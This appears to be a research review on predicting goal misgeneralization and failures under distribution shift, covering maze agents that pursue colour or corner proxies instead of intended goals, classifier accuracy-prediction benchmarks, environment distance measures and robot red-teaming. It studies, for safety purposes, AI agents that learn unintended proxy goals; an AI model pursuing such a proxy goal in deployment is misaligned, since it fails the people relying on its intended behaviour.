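In one experiment, a mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. At test time, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs where the red line was in the way. It seemed to have learned the colour rather than the shape.

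Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first found two flaws in the set-up. The game shrinks each picture before passing it to the agent, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. The two yellow objects were also slightly different shades. The researchers therefore redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. These changes also cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes, so they could train more than 1,000 agents and test them on over 10 million episodes.

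The first agent trained in the new version still preferred the yellow gem. The researchers then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 mazes. Using an invisible object, they found that an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference. They also checked capability by counting the steps taken to reach an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and about 96 for one that moves at random.

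Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents in both groups remained fully capable.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace this to how computers store colour. The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the red grid or only the green one, and nothing in training favours either. An agent that relies on the green grid will detect a green line and may seem to follow shape, while one that relies on the red grid will miss the line and go to the gem.

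To check this, they trained 100 new agents on a plain black background and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent favoured one line over the other explained 56% of the variation in its choices between the yellow gem and the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves 44% of the variation unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape.

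Training more agents revealed rarer goals. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained and tested only ten agents would probably not see such a case.

No measure of the distance between two environments can predict differences like these. Every agent in a group of 100 has the same training environment and the same test environment, so any function of the two gives the same number for all of them. Suppose a share p of the agents pursue the intended goal, and someone uses that number to forecast a probability q. The Brier score is then

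p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A better measure can reduce the second term to zero by bringing q closer to p, but it can't change the first. If the agents split evenly, the best possible score is 0.25, which is also the score for always answering "50%". If 95 out of 100 pursue the intended goal, the best possible score is 0.0475. A distance could still help predict how often a training procedure goes wrong, but not whether the particular agent a developer is about to deploy is one of the failures.

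In these experiments the seed determined both the network's initial weights and which training mazes the generator produced, so the agents did not train on exactly the same mazes. Distances computed separately for each agent, from the mazes it saw, would differ only by chance because all the mazes came from one generator. The experiments also don't separate the effect of the mazes from that of the initial weights.

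Telling the agents apart requires examining the agents themselves. One can use a simple behavioural test, such as the choice between a red and a green line, or look inside the network. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) took the second approach with text classifiers trained to judge strings of brackets. The training examples fit two rules, one requiring the brackets to nest properly and the other requiring only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Networks could learn either rule. On test strings with equal counts but bad nesting, the nesting rule scores 100% and the counting rule 0%. How a network distributed its attention over familiar strings helped predict which rule it would apply to these test strings.

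Halfway through the maze-solving mouse's network, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels (out of 128) whose activity follows the position of the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activity of these channels with values recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The network therefore represents where the cheese is, even though the mouse often goes to the corner. Increasing a single activation in one of the channels often sent the mouse to a different part of the maze, although it sometimes ignored the false signal, as it does real cheese.

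### Forecasting from the training history

In the largest recent extension, Brown and Young enlarged their set of maze agents to 298 by adding runs where a second, worthless object was present during training. They then built a model that predicts which of two objects an agent will reach first, using only the sequence of goals it was trained on.

The model gives every object a value, which is the sum of a score for its colour and a score for its shape. Training on an object raises that object's value until it reaches a fixed level. The values of other objects rise or fall with it, by amounts that depend on a table of similarities between features. When training moves to a second goal, the process continues from the scores at the end of the first stage. Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 parameters, most of them for the similarity table, to all 298 agents.

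The fitted numbers show why counting changed features would not reliably predict which object an agent picks. Suppose all scores start at zero and an agent trains on a red cross, then has to choose between a blue cross (right shape, wrong colour) and a red ring (right colour, wrong shape). The published similarities give these objects values of 0.90 and 0.35, so among the runs where the agent reaches one of them, it should pick the blue cross about 63% of the time. If the agent had trained on a red diamond, a blue diamond and a red ring would have values of 0.60 and 0.68, and it should pick the blue diamond only about 48% of the time. In both cases one object differs from the goal in colour and the other in shape, but the cross is a more conspicuous shape to these networks than the diamond.

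Excluding near-ties, the model correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% after also excluding episodes where the agent reached neither object. A version given only the last training goal scored 77.3% and 71.7%, while a version given all the goals but not their order scored 87.1% and 78.6%, almost as well as the full model. Earlier goals therefore strongly affect these agents' choices, but the order of the goals matters much less on average. Order had its clearest effects when the two goals shared a feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a stronger preference for red, and a much weaker preference for the cross shape, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

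These accuracies are for the same data used to fit the parameters, but the model's errors were only slightly larger for training histories that Brown and Young had held back. Parameters fitted on agents with one training goal also gave useful predictions for agents with two.

However, the model was trained on data from only one kind of network. These agents generally put shape before colour, whereas the mouse in Langosco and colleagues' experiment, which used a different network and different pictures, followed colour. Brown and Young also used only one seed for each training history, so they could not measure how much two agents with the same history would differ.

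## Large comparisons on image and text classifiers

The experiments on agents cover a few small games. Classifiers take less compute to train and test, so researchers have compared ways of predicting failure across thousands of them and dozens of datasets. Some classifiers also rely on a spurious feature, which accompanies the right answer in training without determining it. For example, a network may recognise waterbirds by the water behind them, much as a mouse may find cheese by running to the corner.

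Classifiers are only a partial analogy for agents because their mistakes, unlike an agent's, don't change their later inputs. A classifier's accuracy can also fall either because the new images are hard to read or because a spurious feature it learned no longer predicts the label. The first resembles a capability failure and the second resembles goal misgeneralization, but most of these comparisons count them together.

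### Predicting accuracy from a model's own outputs

The broadest comparison is by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, who tested ten prediction methods on 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets, 27 of images and two of text. Each method gets a trained model, labelled validation data that resemble the training data, and unlabelled data from somewhere new. It returns a score that should be higher for models that are more accurate on the new data. Most of the methods use one of these signals:

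- **Confidence.** Average thresholded confidence (ATC) picks a cut-off so that the share of validation inputs above it equals the model's validation accuracy. If the model is 90% accurate and 90% of validation inputs have a confidence above 0.6, the cut-off is 0.6. If only 70% of the new inputs are above 0.6, the predicted accuracy is 70%.
- **Agreement.** Several models answer the same new inputs, and the method predicts accuracy from how often they give the same answer.
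- **Transport.** Confidence optimal transport (COT) computes the Wasserstein distance between the answers the model gives on the new data and the correct answers in the validation data. A large distance predicts low accuracy.

Other methods check whether the answer stays the same after small edits to the input, or how varied the answers are.

For each dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked the models by predicted score and by true accuracy, and computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if the correlation is above 0.7.

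| Dataset | What changes | ATC | Agreement | COT | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial noise and blur | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 9 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Freshly collected photos | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 5 |
| iWildCam | Location of wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital that made the tissue slides | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.80 | 2 |
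| Waterbirds | Only waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.96 | 1 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.92 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | 1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the methods work on artificial corruptions, which most earlier papers used as tests, and generally fail on natural shifts. But in their results, nine methods were effective on the natural backgrounds of NICO++, and only four were effective on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted photos that they used only at the most severe level. They suggest that NICO++ is easy because its pictures change a lot while the relation between picture and label changes little.

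The clearest failures are in the bottom three rows, where the test set is a subgroup that contradicts a spurious correlation in the training data. The CelebA task is to tell whether a person has blond hair. Most blond people in the training photos are women, so networks tend to label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. A method that estimates accuracy from confidence therefore predicts high accuracy on this subgroup, even though the network gets most of it wrong.

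Transport did worse than guessing on these subgroups, which can happen when the mix of right answers differs between validation and test. Every bird in the Waterbirds test set is a waterbird. If a quarter of the validation photos show waterbirds, a perfect model's test answers will be far from the validation mix, so the method will predict low accuracy. A model that answers "waterbird" for only a quarter of the test photos will match the validation mix, so the method will predict high accuracy even though the model is wrong three times out of four. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the transport methods assume the mix of right answers changes little.

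To check whether narrow test groups are difficult in themselves, they predicted accuracy separately for each type of object in PACS, a dataset of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These groups have no strong spurious correlation, and the average correlations for five methods ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. This supports the view that spurious correlations cause much of the difficulty, although the five did not include the transport methods. The evidence on subgroups is also more limited than the size of the benchmark suggests. Each of the three datasets has 30 models, but these come from only six combinations of network and initial weights, with five random seeds each, and the CelebA test group contains 180 photos.

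Agreement between models is misleading when they share a mistake. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, note that agreement can even rise while the answers are consistently wrong. They therefore compare a model's answers with a reference that combines those answers with the answers of a separate, broadly trained model. The average error in predicted error rates was 6.53 percentage points when the outside model was CLIP, which is trained on images and captions, against 6.72 for the best older method. The error rose to 7.32 with SigLIP, so the gain depends on the choice of outside model. Their tests do not include Waterbirds, CelebA or CheXpert, where an independent reference might help most.

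### Ranking models and ranking environments

ODP-Bench ranks many models on one new dataset. A developer with one agent and several possible places to deploy it needs to rank environments. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate tasks. A distance between two datasets cannot rank models, just as it could not distinguish agents that differed only in their random seed. It could help rank environments, but Deng and colleagues report that earlier work often found an inconsistent relation between distance and accuracy.

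They recommend combining confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly a model spreads its answers over the possible classes. A model that confidently calls every animal a dog has high confidence and low dispersity. Their preferred score, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of the table of output probabilities. It rises with both confidence and dispersity, and they found it the most robust score for both tasks. But in ODP-Bench, its correlation with accuracy was 0.93 on CIFAR-10-C and only 0.26 on ImageNet-V2, and it was not among the four strongest methods overall. How reliable a score looks depends heavily on which test datasets are used.

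### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Four years earlier, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, had proposed measuring two kinds of change separately. Both concern features that do not determine the right answer, such as the colour of a handwritten digit. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two environments, like a colour that never appeared in training. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but go with different answers. If z is a feature value, y a label, and p and q the probabilities in training and testing, then

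diversity shift = ½ · Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, over values found in only one environment

correlation shift = ½ · Σ √(p(z) · q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, over values found in both

For continuous features, integrals replace the sums over z. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half the digits are red and half green in both environments. In training, 10% of red digits and 90% of green ones belong to the first class. In testing, 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones do. Each colour contributes 0.5 · (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8 to the sum, and the correlation shift is half the total of 1.6, or 0.8. The diversity shift is 0 because both colours appear in both environments.

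The mouse in the maze faces a correlation shift. Every maze has corners, but how often the corner is the right place to go changes. Repainting the walls in a new colour would be a diversity shift.

Ye and colleagues tested their measures on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green digits, by varying a setting that controls how strongly colour correlates with the label. The setting was 0.1 in training. In the last row, they also added blue, which was absent from training. Earth mover's distance is another name for the Wasserstein distance.

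| Setting in the test data | Earth mover's distance | Maximum mean discrepancy | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 (no change) | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1, with blue added | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.00 |

The two general-purpose distances barely changed when the meaning of the colours did, probably because the overall amounts of red and green and the mix of digits stayed the same, and only the pairing of colour with digit changed. A classifier that relies on colour would fail badly on the first row, and the distances would give almost no warning. This failure is the closest counterpart in supervised learning to a proxy goal diverging from the intended one.

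Correlation shift is harder to estimate. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell which environment an example came from, given the picture and its label, and then compare the features it has learned. This requires labelled examples from the new environment, as does estimating the joint error λ.

A large correlation shift also does not prove that a model will fail. Ye and colleagues warn that neither number measures how difficult a dataset is. They use the numbers to choose training methods, because none of the 15 specialised methods they tried beat ordinary training on both kinds of shift. They also found a sizeable correlation shift between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, although people can barely see the difference between the two collections.

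### Earlier tests of distances

Researchers have also tested directly whether a greater distance means a greater loss of accuracy. Kashyap and colleagues trained a language model on one kind of text and tested it on others, in 130 combinations covering three tasks: labeling parts of speech, finding names of people and places, and judging whether a review was positive. The table gives the correlation between the loss of accuracy and five of their twelve measures of distance.

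| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of a domain classifier | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of word frequencies | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Rényi divergence of word frequencies | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (one version) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Cosine distance | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

The first row uses the second classifier that Ben-David and colleagues train to estimate the H-divergence. A different measure performed best in each task. Cosine distance, a popular choice, was nearly useless in two of them. Simple comparisons of word frequencies did about as well as measures based on a neural network's features. Correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 are enough to rank new kinds of text roughly, but with many pairs in the wrong order. Kashyap and colleagues also assume covariate shift, which rules out cases like the office assistant's.

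A drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure of failure. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (Calderon, Porat and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that scores 90 on the kind of text it was trained on and 75 on two other kinds, B and C, a drop of 15 points in both cases. A model trained on B would have scored 80 on B, and a model trained on C would have scored 70 on C. The original model is therefore 5 points worse on B than the model trained on B, but 5 points better on C than the model trained on C.

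Comparing a model with one trained on the new domain is closer to measuring regret. Across more than 14,000 shifts and 21 language models, Calderon and colleagues found that harder text often explained a large drop in performance. Some of the correlations that Kashyap and colleagues report may therefore reflect the difficulty of the new text rather than poor generalisation.

In *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2021), Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab tested domain adaptation theory on about 12,000 image classifiers, which they trained in the ordinary way on three datasets. For one dataset, the networks learned from digits rotated by 30 to 75 degrees and then had to recognise digits at other angles. For each network, they estimated the three terms in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues, using the network's own features to measure the divergence.

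These terms only weakly predicted which networks would generalise. The joint error λ was usually small, as the theory assumes, but many networks did well on new data even though a second classifier could easily tell their features on the old data from those on the new. The divergence included differences that had no effect on the networks' answers. Measures with less theoretical backing predicted better, including the average uncertainty of the network's outputs and maximum mean discrepancy.

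Maximum mean discrepancy did well here but failed on Colored MNIST, where its weakness was with correlation shift. It responded strongly to the new colour there too. One of the three datasets here was PACS, which Ye and colleagues class as mostly diversity shift, and rotating digits to new angles also introduces unfamiliar pictures. Success on datasets of unfamiliar pictures is therefore little evidence that the measure would detect a failing proxy.

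### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy on data like the training data is often a better predictor than any of these distances. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' accuracy on such data with their accuracy on shifted data. The two were strongly correlated for variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, satellite images, wildlife photos and a task of judging an object's position. The correlation held across network designs, amounts of training data and training times, and it was stronger than domain adaptation theory would suggest.

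The line shows which model is likely to do best, but a developer needs some labelled data from the new environment to locate it. Miller and colleagues also found the relationship weaker in some cases, including certain artificial corruptions and the tissue slides of Camelyon17. On those slides, higher agreement between models also went with lower accuracy in ODP-Bench.

The exception that matters most for goals occurs when the training data contain a strong spurious correlation. Ye and colleagues observe that very high training accuracy then often goes with low accuracy in new environments. Suppose colour gives the right label for 90% of training digits but only 10% of test digits, while shape gives the right label for 75% of both. A network that relies on colour will have higher training accuracy than one that relies on shape, so choosing between them by training accuracy selects the one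 that does worse in testing.

### Predicting without any data from the new environment

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to rank models before any data from the new environment exist. They feed a model pairs of familiar images that should get similar answers, such as successive chest X-rays of one patient, and random pairs from different patients. The score is

STAMP = 1 − (average squared difference in output for matched pairs) / (the same for random pairs)

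If the averages are 0.02 and 0.10, the score is 0.8. A high score means the outputs vary with what the image shows and not with incidental details of how it was taken.

Across 44 chest X-ray models, STAMP's rank correlation with performance was between 0.84 and 0.86 on X-rays from three outside sources. On a fourth dataset, which covers only pneumonia, it was 0.31, but it rose to 0.66 when Mahbub and Biswas calculated STAMP for pneumonia alone. Over the four datasets, the correlation averaged 0.72 for STAMP, 0.38 for ATC and 0.32 for agreement, although only the last two used the new images.

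But each model's ordinary performance on the original hospital data did slightly better still, with an average of 0.73. For medical images, STAMP was about as good as accuracy on the line. STAMP added more for 27 ImageNet models. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.98 on ObjectNet, a set of photos with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, and at least 0.91 on four other shifts. After accounting for ordinary ImageNet accuracy, the correlations were still 0.66 to 0.95.

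STAMP gives one score per model, so it can compare models but cannot show which of two hospitals is riskier for the same model. A distance between datasets has the opposite limitation. STAMP could also give a high score to a model that relies on a proxy. Two training photos of waterbirds will usually both show water, so a network that looks only at the background would give them similar answers and score highly. Mahbub and Biswas did not test STAMP on groups like waterbirds on land, and they expect it to perform worse when the relation between image and label changes.

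### When distance points the wrong way

Distance from the training data can even rank new inputs in reverse. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) constructed such a case in *Exactness at Inference* with the function sin(x² + y²). The training data were 1,200 points in a quarter-ring between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the test points lay farther out, up to 4 units.

The function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u grows by 2π, or about 6.28. Training covers values of u from 1 to 4.84. A test point at u = 9 has the same answer as one at u = 2.72, which is inside that range, so someone who knows the period can look the answer up in the training data. A point at u = 6 has no such counterpart. The test region therefore divides into bands:

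| Distance from the origin | u | Do the training data and the period fix the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20 to 2.70 | 4.84 to 7.28 | No |
| 2.70 to 3.34 | 7.28 to 11.12 | Yes |
| 3.34 to 3.68 | 11.12 to 13.57 | No |
| 3.68 to 4.00 | 13.57 to 16 | Yes |

The training data do not fix the answer in the band closest to them, but they do in the farthest band. A ranking by distance is usually scored by its AUC, the probability that it correctly orders a random pair of points, one with a fixed answer and one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The farthest band holds 39% of the points with a fixed answer, and these are farther out than every point without one. The other 61% are farther out than half of the points without one. The point with a fixed answer is therefore the more distant of a random pair with probability 0.39 + 0.61 · 0.5, or about 0.69. This matches the AUC of 0.69 in the wrong direction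 that Rocha and colleagues measured.

The reversal concerns which answers the data determine, not which answers a neural network gets right. An ensemble of six networks did badly in both kinds of band, with average errors of 4.43 where the data determined the answer and 4.21 where they did not, although the function stays between −1 and 1. A warning based on distance would have been justified for those networks, but misplaced for a program that searched over formulas, recovered the exact function and was correct to within rounding error in the bands where the data determined the answer. The example is also artificial because it uses a repeating function, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur in practice.

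Comparing the six networks would not have helped. Their disagreement was only about a quarter as large as their error, and it was greater, on average, where the data determined the answer than where they did not. Rocha and colleagues attribute this misleading agreement to how such networks extrapolate. Beyond the training data, the networks' outputs continue in nearly straight lines, often in the same direction, so the networks can agree closely while all of them are wrong.

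## Tests in reinforcement-learning transfer and robotics

Researchers in reinforcement-learning transfer and robotics have tested whether a measure of distance between environments can predict how well an agent, not just a classifier, will perform. Transfer researchers reuse what an agent learned in one task to speed up learning in another, and want to know in advance which old task will help. Roboticists want to predict how a robot will perform in a new setting without running hundreds of trials there. Transfer researchers mostly measure learning speed and roboticists measure success rates, but neither group routinely records which goal the agent pursued.

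### Distances from models and distances from performance

*A taxonomy for similarity metrics between Markov decision processes* (García, Visús and Fernández, 2022) divides the available distances into two families. Model-based distances, such as total variation, bisimulation distance and EPIC, compare the parts of two decision processes, such as their transition laws or rewards. A developer can compute them before any transfer, but most require the exact models or good approximations.

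Performance-based distances compare agents that have trained in both environments, or measure the transfer gain, the benefit of starting from old knowledge instead of from scratch. Measures of this gain include the jumpstart (the improvement in performance before any further learning), the final performance, and the time the agent needs to reach that final performance.

García and colleagues report a general consensus that transfer gain is the best measure of similarity. But to compute it, a developer has to run the experiment whose result they want to predict. As a compromise, some methods run each old policy in the new task for a few episodes and favour the one with the highest average reward. These trials are fine in a simulated maze, but less so on a robot that could hurt someone.

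They also doubt that any one distance suits every problem. For example, if two mazes differ only in where the goal is, comparing their rewards entry by entry gives the same distance whether the goal has moved by one square or to the opposite corner.

### Tests that scored learning

Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues (2014), in *An Automated Measure of MDP Similarity for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the distance between two tasks from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. They train a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its inputs, on transitions from the old task. Then they feed it transitions from the new task and use the average reconstruction error as the distance.

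They tested it on three standard control problems: balancing a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. They made 150 variants of each problem by changing physical constants such as damping and mass, with 50 variants in each of three regimes that differ in how the system oscillates. They then transferred what an agent had learned on one oscillating variant to the others and averaged the jumpstart over 300 episodes. Variants at a smaller distance from the one the agent had learned on generally had a larger jumpstart, with all three learning algorithms they used.

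They call this correlation strong but plot it without giving a coefficient. The three regimes may account for much of it. A distance that only sorted variants into the right regime would also correlate with the jumpstart, even if it could not rank the 50 variants within a regime.

The recorded transitions also don't include the reward. If the pendulum's target angle changed but its physics didn't, the distance would stay the same, even though the old policy would hold the pendulum at the wrong angle.

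Song, Gao and colleagues (2016) do include rewards in *Measuring the Distance Between Finite Markov Decision Processes*. They compute a bisimulation distance between every state in one environment and every state in the other, then combine these distances into a single number in two ways. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance between any state and its closest match in the other environment. The Kantorovich distance, which the bisimulation metric also uses, gives every state in an environment equal weight and is the smallest overall distance that any matching of the two sets of states can achieve.

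They illustrate the difference between the Hausdorff and Kantorovich distances with two four-square mazes, identical except that one has an obstacle where the other has an open square. The open square is at distance 20 from every state in the other maze, so the Hausdorff distance is 20. The Kantorovich distance gives that square only a quarter of the weight and comes to 8.75.

In the main test, they transferred knowledge from a series of 10-by-10 mazes to a target maze of the same size. They measured how many iterations a planning algorithm needed and how much reward a learning agent collected in its first 50 episodes, averaging over 50 repetitions. Both results got worse as the Kantorovich distance grew, but showed no such relation to the Hausdorff distance. Here too, the evidence is scatter plots without coefficients.

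The Hausdorff distance did better in a second experiment, which used 100 source mazes. Planning took 20 iterations without transfer, 1 when it started from the closest maze, 11 from the second closest, and 14 or 15 from the third. The results were almost the same for both distances. So a distance may be useful for picking a few good sources even if it ranks the full set badly.

Banse, Renganathan and Jungers (2024), in *A Cantor-Kantorovich Metric Between Markov Decision Processes with Application to Transfer Learning*, compare whole trajectories. Two trajectories that first differ at step k are 2⁻ᵏ apart, so early differences count for more. The distance between two environments is the Kantorovich distance between the trajectories that a policy produces in each.

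Their target was a 10-by-10 grid where the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.5 and in each of the other three with probability 1/6. They generated 100 source grids that differed only in δ, the probability of moving in the chosen direction, and drew each δ at random between 0 and 1. For sources with δ below 0.5, they report a strong correlation between distance and jumpstart. For the other sources, transfer always helped because the best policy in the source was also the best in the target.

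A calculation with total variation shows that the size of the change is not enough to predict whether a policy will still work. Away from the edges of the grid, the total variation between source and target is |δ − 0.5|, which is 0.5 at both δ = 1 and δ = 0. At δ = 1, the agent always goes where it chooses, and its policy still works in the target. At δ = 0, the agent goes anywhere except where it chooses, so a good policy chooses "left" to avoid going left. In the target, that policy tends to move the agent away from the goal. The reward is the same in all these grids, so an agent that planned again in the target would have no trouble.

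All these studies score the agent on the new task's reward, and in all but the jumpstart tests the agent also keeps learning from that reward. When it does, it needs only some extra training to correct a goal left over from the old task. A deployed agent that no longer learns cannot correct its goal this way.

### Predicting a robot's success from edited photos

The most direct test of a distance on real hardware is RoboART, a method that Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, designed to find a robot policy's weaknesses without running it in new conditions. It works in five steps:

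1. Take camera images from the start of episodes that the policy did not train on. An image-editing model changes each one according to a written instruction, such as adding a person close to the table. It makes four versions, and a second model picks the best or rejects them all.
2. Run each edited image through the policy's network and record the activity of an internal layer. This list of numbers is the image's embedding.
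3. Find the k ordinary training images whose embeddings are closest to it, and average the cosine distance to them. Cosine distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them.
4. Flag the image as an anomaly if this average is above a threshold.
5. Predict a success rate of one minus the share of images flagged.

RoboART sets the threshold from unedited images. If the robot succeeds 65% of the time in ordinary conditions, the threshold is the distance that about 35% of unedited images exceed. A technique called conformal prediction adjusts it slightly for the limited number of images. If 90 out of 100 edited images exceed the threshold, RoboART predicts a success rate of 10%. Average thresholded confidence works the same way for classifiers, with confidence in place of distance. Neither method needs to identify which cases will fail, as long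 as the share of flagged cases rises and falls with the failure rate.

Majumdar and colleagues tested two policies for controlling a robot arm to grasp an object that the operator had pointed out. They trained both on more than 3,000 demonstrations. One was a diffusion policy, which starts from a random movement and refines it step by step. The other was a hybrid that used a conventional motion planner to move the arm toward the object. Each succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials.

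The experimenters then changed one thing at a time: three colours of lighting, three colours of table background, four distracting objects, a person near the table, and the height of the table. They ran each policy at least 20 times in each of the twelve conditions, for more than 500 trials in total. To check the detector separately from the image editor, they also applied it to real photos from the trials.

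| | Hybrid policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with success, edited images | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Mean error in predicted success rate, edited images | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Rank correlation with success, real photos | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mean error in predicted success rate, real photos | 0.20 | 0.21 |

RoboART correctly predicted that changing the height of the table would affect success far more than having a person stand nearby. The person made almost no difference, while the height change cut success from about 65% to about 10%, even though the demonstrations included objects in many positions on the table.

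With 20 trials per condition, the measured success rates are uncertain enough that even a perfect forecast would miss them by up to about 0.09 on average. The hybrid policy's error of 0.10 is therefore about as low as this experiment could show. Majumdar and colleagues describe an error of 0.19 as roughly within the noise too, but that is true of a single condition and not of an average over twelve. The rank correlations are also imprecise, since with twelve conditions a measured correlation of 0.7 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

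The predictions also depend on settings that a developer would have to choose in advance. Across different numbers of neighbours and reference images, the rank correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 for the hybrid policy and from 0.17 to 0.75 for the diffusion policy. The 0.17 came from averaging over 250 neighbours among 2,000 reference images, and 100 neighbours gave 0.69. In the test with real photos, the usual threshold flagged most of the diffusion policy's images, so the experimenters set it as if the policy succeeded 80% of the time in ordinary conditions, instead of 65%. A developer without hardware results would not have known that the original threshold was too strict.

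The ranking was good enough to guide further data collection. The experimenters collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the hybrid policy was predicted to do worst (blue light, a blue background and the changed table height) and trained it further. Its success rate rose to between two and seven times the old rate in those conditions, and to between two and five times under other colours of light and background, for which they had collected no data. This wider improvement makes it harder to tell how much the choice of conditions mattered, because data from other unusual conditions might also have helped.

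RoboART cannot detect changes that do not show in the picture, such as a heavier object that looks the same, but distances between transition laws do detect them.

### Whether the policy's own embedding helps

There is a good argument for using embeddings from the policy's own network. Embeddings from a general-purpose image network may change a lot when a person stands beside the table, even if that part of the picture does not affect the policy's actions. But Majumdar and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of embedding; their ablations vary only the number of neighbours and the number of reference images.

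Other robotics work gives indirect and mixed evidence. *Mobi-π* (2025) describes a system that looks for a good place for a robot to stand before it starts a task. Among the image embeddings tested, those from DINO, a general-purpose image network, were best at distinguishing familiar views from unfamiliar ones. In *Adapting by Analogy* (2025), a robot used embeddings to look up familiar images that resembled its current view. It succeeded at sweeping up unfamiliar objects 36.67% of the time with DINO's embeddings and 33.34% with the policy's own. On a second task with unfamiliar objects, it never succeeded with either.

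Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, used the policy's embedding to decide which extra demonstrations to collect. They estimated how quickly each kind of demonstration would make the training images resemble those from the target conditions, and compared these estimates with ones based on measured success rates. The scores below are success rates after retraining, averaged over three simulated tasks.

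| Basis for choosing demonstrations | 20 extra demonstrations | 100 extra demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity in the policy's embedding | 63.2% | 66.9% |
| Measured success rates | 61.3% | 68.6% |
| Equal numbers of every kind | 52.5% | 64.1% |

On average, embedding similarity did about as well as measured success, although Zha and colleagues consider measured success slightly more predictive. With 100 demonstrations, however, similarity did worse than an equal split on one of the three tasks (73.4% against 78.5%).

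The policy's own embedding can miss changes that matter to the goal. Suppose an agent has learned to run to the end wall, and its network no longer represents the coin. Moving the coin then barely changes the embedding, so RoboART's rule predicts the ordinary success rate. A generic embedding might still reflect the move, but no one seems to have compared the two on an agent with a known proxy goal.

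### How roboticists score a simulator

A developer can simulate the new environment and run the policy there instead of computing a distance. The developer then needs to know whether success in the simulator predicts success in reality.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed the Sim-vs-Real Correlation Coefficient (SRCC). They scanned a laboratory room in 3D, tested nine navigation models in both the room and its virtual copy, and correlated the models' simulated scores with their real ones. With the simulator settings from a 2019 competition, the SRCC for success rate was only 0.18. For a score that also rewards short paths, the SRCC was 0.603, and the simulator ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

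Much of the gap arose because the simulator let a robot slide along a wall after hitting it. The agents had learned to cut corners by sliding, but the real robot stopped when it hit a wall. The agents apparently still headed for the right place, so this was a capability failure and their goal had not changed. After Kadian and colleagues adjusted a few settings, the SRCC rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5. Since they chose the settings to maximise the correlation, the figures for new agents might be lower.

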